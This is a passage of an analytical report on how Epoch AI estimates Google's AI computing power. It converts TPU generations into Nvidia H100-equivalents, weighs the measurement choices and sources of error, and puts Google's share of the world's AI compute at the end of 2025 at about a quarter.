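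In December 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company had more than a million of the chips in production (APH Networks' *Andy Jassy says Amazon’s Nvidia competitor chip is already a multibillion-dollar business*). Epoch AI inferred 2.5 million from the Project Rainier deployments, 79% more than its corrected figure of 1.4 million.

Amazon's earlier statements had not ruled out 2.5 million, because they gave only minimums and plans. The new figure is also somewhat ambiguous, because gentic news's *AWS Commits 2 Gigawatts of Trainium Capacity to OpenAI* describes it as 1.4 million Trainium chips without saying that all of them were Trainium2. Amazon says Anthropic's Claude models run on more than a million Trainium2 chips. If the 1.4 million includes other generations, the number of Trainium2 chips was lower and Epoch AI's original error was even larger.

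If Epoch AI had overestimated Google's TPUs by the same proportion, the true total at the end of 2025 would be about 2.2 million H100-equivalents instead of almost 4 million. An error that large is less likely in an estimate based on reported revenue, but Google's public statements don't rule it out. The Gemini training runs, the token counts and Alphabet's capex are all compatible with the lower figure.

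A large underestimate of Google's spending would be easier to detect. If Google had spent 79% more on TPUs in 2025 than the estimated $12 billion, the total would be about $21 billion, near the top of the $15 to 22 billion range that Alphabet's capital expenditure allows.

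## Converting TPUs into Nvidia H100 equivalents

A count of chips treats all TPUs alike, although an Ironwood can do almost 12 times as much arithmetic per second as a v5e. It also says little about how Google compares with companies that own other makers' chips. Epoch AI gets around both problems by converting every chip into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents per chip = chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed

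Peak speed is the number of operations a chip would perform each second if all its arithmetic circuits were always busy. It is 1,979 trillion for an H100 and 4,614 trillion for an Ironwood, so one Ironwood counts as 4,614 / 1,979 = 2.33 H100s.

### The ratio for each generation

The right H100 speed to divide by is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion, but that speed applies only with sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Google's specifications list no such mode for TPUs. According to University of Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, the speed without sparsity is half as high. Dividing by 3,958 trillion would halve every TPU's ratio.

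| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion/s) | Peak 8-bit speed (trillion/s) | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| v4 | 275 | 275 | 0.14 | 32 GB | 1.2 TB/s |
| v5e | 197 | 393 | 0.20 | 16 GB | 0.8 TB/s |
| v5p | 459 | 918 | 0.46 | 95 GB | 2.8 TB/s |
| v6e | 918 | 1,836 | 0.93 | 32 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ironwood | 2,307 | 4,614 | 2.33 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |
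| TPU 8t | – | About 6,300 | 3.2 | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s |
| TPU 8i | – | 5,050 or 10,100 | 2.6 or 5.1 | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s |

Most of the TPU figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU v4*, *TPU v5e*, *TPU v5p*, *TPU v6e* and *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. The v5p's 8-bit speed instead comes from the *TPU Hardware Reference* in the documentation for JAX, a programming library used with TPUs. It lists 459 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second for each of the chip's two cores, or 918 trillion for the chip. Google Cloud lists only 459 trillion 8-bit floating-point operations per second for the whole chip, the same as its 16-bit speed, which would make the ratio 0.23. Epoch AI uses a chip's maximum 8-bit speed, so the integer figure applies.

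Google advertises its eighth-generation TPUs by their 4-bit speed, which is 12.6 quadrillion operations per second for the 8t. Gupta and Mugazambi write that 4-bit arithmetic doubles the throughput of the 8t's matrix units, so the chip's 8-bit speed should be about 6.3 quadrillion operations per second.

The 8i is harder to convert because its 8-bit speed is unclear. Gupta and Mugazambi give a 4-bit speed of 10.1 quadrillion operations per second, which suggests half that, 5.05 quadrillion, at 8 bits. But heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports 11.6 quintillion 8-bit operations per second for a pod of 1,152 chips, or 10.1 quadrillion per chip. Either the 8i runs no faster at 4 bits than at 8, or one of the sources gives the wrong number format. The first is plausible because Gupta and Mugazambi mention native 4-bit arithmetic as a feature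 of the 8t only.

This will soon matter for estimates of TPU shipments. If all of the roughly 800,000 TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had been Ironwoods, they would equal 1.9 million H100s, close to You's estimate of 2 million. But 200,000 TPU 8i chips could add either 0.5 million or 1 million H100-equivalents.

The ratios for the two newest chips can be estimated from these figures. *Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) reports that the 8tx uses the same architecture as the 8t, so its ratio is probably also about 3.2. The 8i Max has twice the computing power of the 8i, so it is equivalent to either 5.1 or 10.2 H100s.

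### Converting a million chips

Take a batch of one million TPUs with the same mix as in the earlier price illustration: 60% v6e, 30% v5p and 10% Ironwood. Multiplying each number of chips by its ratio gives:

- v6e: 600,000 × 0.93 = 557,000 H100-equivalents
- v5p: 300,000 × 0.46 = 139,000
- Ironwood: 100,000 × 2.33 = 233,000

(The products use unrounded ratios.) The total is 929,000 H100 equivalents, so the average TPU in the batch is slightly less powerful than an H100. Ironwoods are a tenth of the chips but supply a quarter of the computing power, while the v5p chips, which are three times as numerous as the Ironwoods, supply 15%.

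If 20% of the chips were Ironwoods and 50% were v6e, the total would rise by 15% to about 1.07 million.

### Other ways to count

Peak 8-bit speed is only one way to compare chips. The next table shows how three TPUs and the illustrative batch compare with the H100 on other measures, with the H100 set to 1 for each.

| Measure | v5p | v6e | Ironwood | Batch of one million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed | 0.46 | 0.93 | 2.33 | 929,000 |
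| Peak 8-bit speed, floating-point only | 0.23 | 0.46 | 2.33 | 581,000 |
| Peak 16-bit speed | 0.46 | 0.93 | 2.33 | 929,000 |
| Highest speed at 4 or 8 bits | 0.93 | 1.86 | 2.33 | 1,628,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.83 | 0.49 | 2.20 | 761,000 |
| Memory capacity | 1.19 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 836,000 |
| Power use | 0.37 | 0.18 | 1.15 | 337,000 |

Whether a TPU ranks above or below an H100 can depend on the measure. The v5p has less than half the H100's peak speed and 83% of its memory bandwidth, but 19% more memory. Ironwood is ahead of the H100 on all three measures. The v6e is twice as fast as the v5p at 8-bit precision, but the v5p has 1.7 times the memory bandwidth and three times the memory.

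Epoch AI used 16-bit speed in a 2024 comparison of the largest owners of AI chips. Switching to 8 bits made almost no difference to the ratios, because the H100 and most TPUs run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The exception is the v4, which runs at the same speed at both, so its ratio is 0.28 at 16 bits and 0.14 at 8 bits. Google has few v4 chips compared with later ones, so using 16-bit speed would raise the estimated computing power of the TPUs it bought from 2023 to November 2025 by only about 1%.

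**Integer and floating-point speed.** An 8-bit number can be an integer or a floating-point number, which covers a wider range of values but less precisely. An H100 is equally fast with both. The v5e, v5p and v6e reach their top 8-bit speed only with integers, and Ironwood only with floating-point numbers. If developers use 8-bit floating-point arithmetic on H100s but can't use integers on the older TPUs, those TPUs equal only half as many H100s as Epoch AI's rule implies. The batch then falls to 581,000 H100-equivalents. The total for the TPUs that Google bought from 2023 to November 2025, which included few Ironwoods, would fall by almost half.

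Developers can use integers for training, but it takes extra work. In Google Cloud's *Enabling next-generation AI workloads*, a Salesforce researcher said his team had trained models on the v5p and planned to use a special software library to speed up training with 8-bit integers. The lower total is therefore too pessimistic for a company like Google, which writes software for its own chips. It also doesn't apply to 16-bit work, where the usual ratios hold.

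**4-bit speed.** Newer chips increasingly support 4-bit numbers, which use half the memory of 8-bit ones. Nvidia's datasheet lists no 4-bit speed for the H100, so the table compares the H100's 8-bit speed with each TPU's fastest 4-bit or 8-bit speed. This doubles the ratios of the v5p and v6e, which support 4-bit integers, and leaves Ironwood's unchanged.

The performance gain Google advertises also depends on the number format. Google Cloud says an 8t pod has nearly three times the computing power of an Ironwood pod, but this compares 121 quintillion operations per second at 4 bits with 42.5 quintillion at 8 bits. At 8 bits, the 8t pod would perform about 60 quintillion, 1.4 times the Ironwood figure. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google acknowledged at the Hot Chips conference that not all of a model's calculations work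 at such low precision.

Nvidia's newest hardware is also faster at 4-bit precision. Tom's Hardware gives the Rubin R200 a 4-bit training speed of 35 quadrillion operations per second, 2.8 times that of the TPU 8t. The R200 has 3.4 times the 8t's memory bandwidth and 1.3 times its memory capacity, so one R200 could count as anything from 1.3 to 3.4 TPU 8t chips, depending on the measure.

To compare power, the table divides each TPU's IT power by 1,472 watts, the figure Epoch AI derived from CoreWeave's Nvidia chips. This overstates the difference between the companies' chips, because the v5p and v6e figures are measured averages while CoreWeave's is based on power capacity. The ratio also depends on whether it counts only the chip or other IT equipment as well. XPU.pub estimates that an Ironwood chip alone draws about 1,000 watts, which is 1.4 times the H100's maximum of 700 watts, compared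 with 1.15 times in the table.

Measuring computing power by electricity use overstates inefficient chips relative to efficient ones. Converting power into H100-equivalents therefore requires knowing the chips' efficiency, and Epoch AI's 2024 comparison shows how much the result depends on efficiency. SemiAnalysis had reported that Google's TPUs were in data centers drawing over 1 gigawatt. Epoch AI converted this to about 650,000 H100s by assuming that the whole fleet was as efficient as the v4. By then Google had far more v5e chips than v4 chips, and a gigawatt of v5e chips equals about 1.4 million H100s, although some of the reported gigawatt may have gone to cooling.

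### Why the unit suits training better than inference

Before a chip can multiply numbers, it has to fetch them from memory. Whether arithmetic or memory limits its speed depends on how many operations it performs with each number it fetches.

In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together and uses each of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns) for all of them. Each time the chip fetches a weight from memory, it can do thousands of operations with it, so memory can usually keep up. Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* describes training large models from scratch as limited by computing speed and by communication between chips. Peak arithmetic speed is a reasonable guide to computing speed, but H100-equivalents leave out communication between chips.

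A model answering a user generates one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights again for each token. Suppose a model has 20 billion weights of 8 bits each, which take up 20 gigabytes, and a chip serves a single user. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can generate at most about 167 tokens a second. Each token takes about 40 billion operations (one multiplication and one addition per weight), so at that rate the chip performs 6.7 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of its peak. A v6e, which counts as 0.93 H100s, can generate at most 82 tokens a second, about half as many as an H100.

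Serving many users at once makes better use of the arithmetic circuits, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to every user's request. Each byte of weights then supports two operations per user. An H100 can perform 591 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte, so it needs about 300 simultaneous users to keep its circuits busy. Ironwood needs about the same number. The v6e needs about 560, because its memory bandwidth is low relative to its arithmetic speed.

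The v6e may not have room for that many. Besides the weights, a chip has to store data about each user's conversation and read it separately for every user. With 20 gigabytes of weights loaded, a v6e has 12 gigabytes left for conversations and an H100 has 60. Google can split a large model across several TPUs, but the chips then have to exchange data as they work. Serving more users at once also makes each of them wait longer. A chip's inference speed therefore depends on its memory, its network and how quickly users need an answer.

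Google's eighth-generation designs reflect this difference. The 8i has 33% more memory and 32% more bandwidth than the 8t, even though its advertised 4-bit speed is 20% lower. According to ServeTheHome, Google said at Hot Chips that inference needs more high-bandwidth memory per unit of computing power.

### Peak and achieved speed

Even in training, chips run well below their peak. They wait for data from memory or from other chips, and some operations don't use the matrix units at all. Engineers measure the result as model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of peak speed that goes into calculations the model needs. A ratio based on achieved speed would be:

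achieved ratio = peak ratio × (TPU's MFU ÷ H100's MFU)

Suppose a v6e reaches 50% of its peak on some model and an H100 reaches 40%. The v6e is worth 0.93 × 50/40 = 1.16 H100s. If the percentages are reversed, it is worth 0.74. A modest difference in utilization can therefore decide which chip is faster. Utilization matters less for Ironwood, which is faster than an H100 unless its MFU is less than 43% of the H100's.

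Utilization depends on the network and software as well as the chip. Google Cloud reports that changing how v5p chips connect to each other raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) by 1 to 2 percentage points in some experiments. A system that started at 40% would do 2.5 to 5% more work on the same hardware, but its H100-equivalent count would not change.

A chip's peak 8-bit speed can be far from the speed a user gets. Salesforce reported that the v5p trained its models up to twice as fast as the v4, but under Epoch AI's rule the v5p is 3.3 times as powerful. The v5p's peak 16-bit speed is only 1.7 times the v4's, which is closer to the gain Salesforce saw before it adopted 8-bit integers. The rest of that gain may have come from memory bandwidth, which is 2.3 times the v4's. Salesforce's figure is weak evidence about v5p chips in general, because it was one customer's best result, quoted in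 Google's launch announcement.

Google's "goodput" figures measure the share of time a system spends doing productive work instead of, for example, recovering from a failure. Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives a target of over 97% for the 8t. A system that meets this target but runs at 40% of its peak while working still achieves only about 39% of its peak overall.

### Why Epoch AI uses peak speed

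Chip makers publish peak speeds, so anyone can check a conversion based on them or repeat it with a different rule. The result also doesn't change when engineers improve the software or an owner switches from training to inference. Converting by achieved speed would require data on what each company runs and how well it runs, which outsiders rarely have.

The same rule works for chips from different makers. Epoch AI counts about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips as one H100, so Amazon's 1.4 million come to about 930,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost the same as the total for the illustrative batch of one million TPUs, even though Amazon has 40% more chips.

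Epoch AI calls the conversions approximate and says they are most accurate for training. It notes that chips also differ in memory and software stability, so H100-equivalents from different makers may not do the same amount of useful work.

These differences don't all cancel out in a large fleet. About two-thirds of the computing power of the TPUs Google bought from 2023 to November 2025 came from the v6e, which has little memory for its speed. If Epoch AI compared memory bandwidth or capacity instead of peak speed, the total for those TPUs would be about a fifth lower. The totals for some Nvidia owners would be higher. The H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it has the same peak speed as the H100, but it has higher bandwidth and 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Google's lead in inference over a company with many H200s would therefore be smaller than its lead in H100-equivalents.

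## Why counts based on Nvidia sales understate Google

Google looks like a fairly small buyer of AI chips in counts that include only Nvidia's. The research firm Omdia estimated 2024 purchases of Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, at 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google (Confino, 2024, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*). Omdia's figure for Oracle was 125,000, which put Google fourth among the five US hyperscalers. Data Center Dynamics also lists ByteDance and Tencent ahead of Google, with about 230,000 each, as well as xAI and Tesla, with about 200,000 combined.

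Google ranks first once TPUs are included. Epoch AI's TPU counts for 2024 convert to about 730,000 H100-equivalents, more than four times Google's Hopper purchases. The table's last column adds TPUs to Google's total and in-house chips to Amazon's. Amazon's total is a range because Epoch AI is uncertain how many older chips Amazon made.

| Company | Hopper chips bought in 2024 | With TPUs or Amazon's chips, in H100-equivalents |
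|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 485,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 | 224,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 440,000–600,000 |
| Google | 169,000 | About 900,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 125,000 |

The table leaves out AMD's chips, of which Meta bought 173,000 and Microsoft 96,000, according to Omdia estimates reported in heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators*. Each AMD chip would have to equal about four H100s for either company to catch up with Google.

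Omdia also counted in-house chips, and credited Google and Meta with about 1.5 million each. With Epoch AI's mix of generations, 1.5 million TPUs equal about 500,000 H100s. Adding Google's Nvidia chips brings its total to about 670,000 H100-equivalents, still ahead of Microsoft. Meta's in-house chips were probably much weaker than TPUs. Meta paid Broadcom about $987 million that year, or at most $660 per chip if Omdia's count is right, while the average TPU cost Google $3,600.

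### Why the TPUs are missing

Until 2026, Google was the only buyer of TPUs, and it never resold them. Analysts who track chip sales rely on vendors' revenue, shipments by server makers and prices paid by many customers. For TPUs, the only sale was from Broadcom to Google, and Broadcom reported it together with other products. Omdia (2024) said the number of custom processors Google buys is "typically kept under wraps". Omdia used Broadcom's AI revenue target to estimate TPU sales at $6 billion to $9 billion for the year, depending on how much of the revenue came from networking. Epoch AI's later estimate of $7 billion to $7.5 billion is near the middle of that range.

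Many published counts exclude TPUs because they cover only GPUs (graphics processing units), the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell. The research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million of the 3.85 million data center GPUs sold in 2023, or 98%, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023*. Adding the roughly 1 million TPUs that Google bought that year would lower Nvidia's share to 77%. TechInsights knew about the TPUs, since TweakTown quotes its analyst James Sanders as saying that Google was technically the third-largest provider of data center chips by revenue.

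Market shares in dollars do include TPUs when analysts have an estimate for them, but they understate Google's computing power because TPUs are cheap. A v6e costs Google about $4,100, or $4,400 per H100-equivalent. An H100 costs about $25,000, based on Huang's statement that Nvidia earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper chips. If Google bought v6e chips and another company bought H100s, each with the computing power of 1 million H100s, Google would pay $4.4 billion and the other company would pay $25 billion. Google would have half of their combined computing power but only 15% of the spending.

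The difference is smaller for most other pairs of chips:

| Chip | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|
| v5e | $13,600 |
| v5p | $12,900 |
| v6e | $4,400 |
| Ironwood | $5,100 |
| H100 | $25,000 |
| GB200, per GPU | $13,000–17,000 |

The row for the GB200, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell, uses Epoch AI's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 and counts each GPU as 2.5 H100s. In 2024, Google bought mostly v5e and v5p chips while others bought H100s, and it paid about half as much as they did for the same peak speed. In 2025, when the main chips were Google's v6e and Nvidia's Blackwell, Google paid between a quarter and a third as much.

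Part of this gap arises because Nvidia's price covers the design of the chip and its software, whereas Google pays its own TPU engineers separately. Nvidia also has a higher profit margin than Broadcom. If Broadcom earned Nvidia's 75% margin on the v6e, the chip would cost about $7,000, still far less than an H100.

Revenue shares can understate how much computing power custom chips supply, even when they cover every type of chip. Futurum Group estimated that GPUs brought in $28.5 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024, or 87.6% of the market it tracks. If the rest came from custom chips that cost half as much as GPUs per unit of computing power, those chips would have supplied 22% of the computing power while bringing in 12% of the revenue.

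Google's own spending also understates the role of TPUs. In 2025 Google spent roughly $18 billion on Nvidia hardware and $12 billion on TPUs. But according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, TPUs provided about three-quarters of the computing power Google owned at the end of that year.

### How many Nvidia chips Google has

Google doesn't report its Nvidia purchases, so Epoch AI estimates Google's share of Nvidia's revenue and assigns it the same share of the chips. Bloomberg's analysts put Alphabet at 5.6% of Nvidia's total revenue in January 2025, down from 7% in August 2024 and behind Microsoft (19%), Meta (9.3%) and Amazon (7.5%). Google's share appears to have been steadier than Microsoft's or Meta's. An earlier Bloomberg estimate, reported by Business Insider, had Alphabet at about 6%, Microsoft at 15% and Meta at 13%.

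Omdia's counts give Google 169,000 of the five hyperscalers' 1.2 million chips, which corresponds to 6.3% of Nvidia's revenue if the hyperscalers together accounted for 45%. Epoch AI settled on 7%. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centers, and Epoch AI assumes the hyperscalers bought only data center products from Nvidia, which puts Google's share of data center revenue at 7/0.88, or 8%. The other estimates imply lower shares, from 6.4 to 7.2%.

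Nvidia's disclosures limit how wrong these shares can be. Its executives said that large cloud companies, presumably Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, accounted for about 50% of data center revenue in most quarters of 2025. The 2024 estimates gave Microsoft, Amazon and Google a combined 37%, which would leave an implausible 13% for Oracle. Epoch AI therefore raised Google's share by about two points for 2025. It also subtracted one point because Bloomberg's latest figure for Google was below Amazon's, and ended up at 9%.

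Nvidia's regulatory filings contain more precise percentages but are less useful here, because the customers they describe are usually direct buyers, often server makers that assemble equipment for someone else. TrendForce reported that two unnamed customers made up 39% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2025.

Hyperscalers also pay 5 to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do, according to SemiAnalysis. If hyperscalers make up half the market, they receive 3 to 6% more chips than one would estimate from their share of revenue.

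Epoch AI's totals imply that Google had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. As a rough check, Huang's shipment figures up to October 2025 give a little over 1 million if Google received 8% of the 4 million Hoppers and 9% of the 3 million Blackwells, plus the extra 3 to 6%. The rest could plausibly be older chips, such as the A100, and purchases in the last two months of the year, when Nvidia's sales were still growing fast.

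Epoch AI says that xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents were between a seventh and a quarter of the Nvidia computing power of each of the four largest hyperscalers, which would give Google at least 2.2 million rather than 1.3 million. Adding almost 4 million for TPUs would bring Google's total to about 6 million, well above the 5 million that Epoch AI publishes. The figure of 1.3 million is more credible because it agrees with both the published total and Huang's figures.

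An error in Google's estimated share of Nvidia's sales would matter less than an error in the TPU count. Epoch AI considers a share of 5% or less in 2025 very unlikely. Even a 5% share would lower the estimate of Google's total compute by only about 400,000 H100-equivalents, or less than a tenth.

### The GB200 order and the TPU shortage

Google also kept buying from Nvidia on a large scale, according to news reports. In August 2024, The Information reported that Google had ordered more than 400,000 GB200 chips for well over $10 billion, according to Data Center Dynamics. "GB200 chips" could mean single GPUs or GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two Blackwell GPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2024). HSBC estimated the price of a superchip at $60,000 to $70,000, so 400,000 of them would have cost at least $24 billion. Epoch AI puts the order at about $15 billion, which fits 400,000 single GPUs much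 better.

Those GPUs would equal about 1 million H100s, roughly as much as Epoch AI's method gives Google for all its Nvidia purchases in 2025. Google may not have received all of them, because customers canceled or delayed some GB200 orders after the racks overheated. But The Information reported in January 2025 that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks. That is about 5% of Nvidia's data center revenue for 2025, so Epoch AI doubts that Google's share was lower.

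Google buys many GPUs even though its own chips are much cheaper. The analyst who described a TPU shortage said it forced Google to fill its data centers with GPUs. Google also needs GPUs for cloud customers whose software runs on Nvidia's chips. If the shortage is the main reason for these purchases, Google's share of Nvidia's sales should fall as TPU production grows. Epoch AI's data can't show whether this happened in 2025, because Epoch inferred Google's share that year mostly from figures for the hyperscalers as a group.

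In 2026, Google also began renting GPUs. It agreed to pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. The Next Web reports that Google called this "bridge capacity" to meet demand for its Gemini Enterprise service. The price works out to about $8,400 a month per GPU, compared with about $3,800 in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, as described by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), though Google may be getting newer chips.

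The high price suggests that Google needed computing power urgently, but not necessarily that it lacked TPUs. SpaceX provides running data centers, so the deal would also make sense if Google was short of electricity or buildings. Counts of what Google owns leave these GPUs out, and counts of Nvidia's sales assign them to SpaceX.

### How an early comparison included TPUs

In 2024, Epoch AI compared the largest owners of AI chips by adding a separate TPU estimate to a count based on Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's data center revenue between early 2022 and July 2024 was $111 billion, about $90 billion of it from AI chips. Epoch AI divided the chip revenue by estimated prices to get the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s, then split these among customers according to each one's estimated share of Nvidia's revenue.

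Epoch AI had no comparable sales figure for TPUs, so it used two industry sources. One was TechInsights's estimate of TPU production, based on the revenue of Broadcom and memory makers. Epoch AI used release dates to work out which TPU models had been produced. The other was SemiAnalysis's figure for the power drawn by Google's TPU data centers.

This estimate put Google's TPUs at the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* quoted the researchers as saying that Google "probably has the most AI compute capacity of any single company". Based on Epoch AI's later figures for shares of Nvidia's revenue (8% for Google and 21% for Microsoft), Google would have had about 840,000 H100-equivalents at the time, including TPUs, and Microsoft 630,000. Without the TPUs, Google would have had only about 240,000.

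The 600,000 figure is fairly consistent with Epoch AI's newer unit counts. By those counts, the TPUs that Google bought in 2023 and 2024 were equivalent to about 920,000 H100s, but many of them arrived after the comparison.

The comparison left out Amazon's in-house chips because Epoch AI saw no public evidence that any company besides Google had deployed its own chips on a large scale. Omdia later estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of them in 2024. The chips were weak, but leaving them out understated Amazon's compute, just as counting only Nvidia's chips understates Google's.

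### Whether including TPUs overstates Google

Counting TPUs by peak speed could make Google look stronger than it is if developers struggle to use them. Most AI developers write software for Nvidia's chips on a programming platform called CUDA. TBPN Digest's *Dylan Patel on Google's TPU going external* (2025), a summary of an interview, reports that Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said only about ten outside customers have the expertise to use TPUs. Buyers also need special cooling and racks three times the usual width, so smaller cloud companies would have to build new facilities.

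Some models are poorly suited to TPU hardware. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, Patel explains that the Chinese company DeepSeek designed parts of its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and that the model runs poorly on TPUs.

These difficulties limit what Google can earn from renting out TPUs much more than what it can do with them itself. Google trains and serves Gemini on TPUs and employs the engineers who write the software for them. Some of the most demanding outside customers also use TPUs. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote in *TPUv7* that Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the two best models at the time, ran mostly on TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported interest from another leading developer. This is consistent with Patel's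 estimate of ten customers, since a few large AI companies can use an enormous number of chips.

In the 2024 ranking, Google's TPUs and Hoppers would fall below Microsoft's Hoppers only if each TPU did less than 43% of the work that its H100-equivalent rating implies. Counting only floating-point speed halves the ratings of the TPUs Google bought that year, which leaves Google with about 530,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than Microsoft's 485,000 Hoppers, but probably less than Microsoft's total with its AMD chips. The choice of number format therefore casts more doubt on Google's 2024 lead than unfamiliar software does, though it makes no difference for 16-bit work.

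Rental prices could help show how useful TPUs are to outsiders, because customers should pay less for chips that do less work. Tom's Hardware lists the v6e at $2.70 an hour on demand, or $2.91 per H100-equivalent. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel says AI labs have signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. The TPU costs more in this comparison, but on-demand prices are usually higher than long-term ones, and a list price doesn't show how many customers pay it. Prices from contracts of similar length and size would be better evidence.

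It would be more direct to have outside developers run the same models on TPUs and Nvidia chips, especially if they recorded how long it took to adapt the software. Google advertises about four times better price-performance for the v6e than for the H100, but based on its own benchmarks. If independent developers reached a similar share of peak speed on both chips after a few weeks of work, there would be little reason to give TPUs less weight in compute estimates. If TPUs still lagged, it would be justified to give less weight to the ones Google rents out, but not to those that run Gemini.

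## Google's share of the world's AI compute

At the end of 2025, Google owned about 3.8 million H100-equivalents of TPUs and 1.3 million of Nvidia chips. The world total was about 20 million, so Google's 5.1 million made up roughly a quarter.

The world total covers Nvidia's and AMD's data center GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that these account for the vast majority of the world's dedicated AI computing power. The total counts chips that have been sold, whether or not they are running.

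### The largest owners

Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives approximate holdings for the other US hyperscalers, based on Epoch AI's data. The table combines these figures with those Epoch AI published itself.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of world total | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.1 million | 25% | TPU, Nvidia |
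| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% | Nvidia, some AMD |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12% | Nvidia, Trainium |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11% | Nvidia, AMD |
| Chinese companies | About 1.1 million | 5% | Huawei, Nvidia |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% | Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% | Nvidia |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% | Nvidia |
| Everyone else | About 3 million | 16% | Mostly Nvidia |

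Network World describes Amazon's chips as an even mix of AMD and Trainium. AMD is probably a mistake for Nvidia, since Epoch AI knows of no major AMD purchases by Amazon.

The figure for Chinese companies is the sum of two Epoch AI estimates. The median estimate for Nvidia chips sold to China through official channels is 400,000 H100-equivalents, and the quarterly estimates for Huawei add up to about 710,000 for 2024 and 2025. The Huawei figure could be too high because Epoch AI assumes that the company sold everything it made.

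"Everyone else" consists largely of neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs. It also includes companies such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

The five US hyperscalers, including Google, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Google had 1.36 million at that time, so its share grew from about 20% then to 25% a year later.

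### How far the share could be off

Google's share depends on three quantities:

share = (TPUs + Google's Nvidia chips) ÷ (TPUs + Google's Nvidia chips + everyone else's chips)

In millions of H100-equivalents, that is (3.8 + 1.3) / (3.8 + 1.3 + 15) = 25.4%.

Google's TPUs count toward both its own total and the world total, so an error in Epoch AI's TPU estimate changes Google's share by less than it would if the world total were fixed. At the bottom of the 90% interval for TPUs, 3.1 million, Google's share is 4.4 million out of 19.4 million, or 23%. At the top, 4.5 million, it is 5.8 million out of 20.8 million, or 28%. Holding the world total at 20 million would give too wide a range, 22% to 29%.

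An error in how Epoch AI divides Nvidia's chips among buyers affects Google's share more than an equal error in the TPU count, because it moves chips between owners without changing the world total. If Google bought 5% of Nvidia's data center products in 2025 instead of 9%, it would have about 400,000 fewer H100-equivalents and its share would be 23.4%. Losing the same amount in TPUs would lower its share to 23.9%.

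The estimate of 15 million for everyone else is also uncertain. Google's share would be 23.6% if the true figure were 10% higher and 27.4% if it were 10% lower. Combining these errors with the low and high ends of the TPU interval widens the range to 21–30%.

Nvidia's disclosures suggest that the 15 million is slightly low. Epoch AI's Nvidia model includes fewer Blackwells than Huang's shipment figures do. Each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the model's total is about 7% too low in H100-equivalents. Correcting this would add roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents to the world total and less than 0.1 million to Google's, making Google's share 24.7%.

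Epoch AI's revisions have changed the share by similar amounts. Before January 2026, its estimate of TPU computing power was about a quarter lower. With that estimate, Google's share at the end of 2025 would be 21%, below the range that the current TPU interval implies.

Epoch AI later made two corrections to its counts for other owners. In March, it cut its Trainium2 count by about 1.1 million chips, or 0.7 million H100-equivalents. In April, it found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", which had inflated the world total by about 1 million. Without these two corrections, Google's share would be 23%. The Oracle error may explain why Network World, writing five days before Epoch AI fixed it, gave the hyperscalers' share as "more than 60%".

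| Assumption | Google (millions) | World (millions) | Google's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 5.1 | 20.1 | 25.4% |
| TPUs at the low end of the interval | 4.4 | 19.4 | 22.7% |
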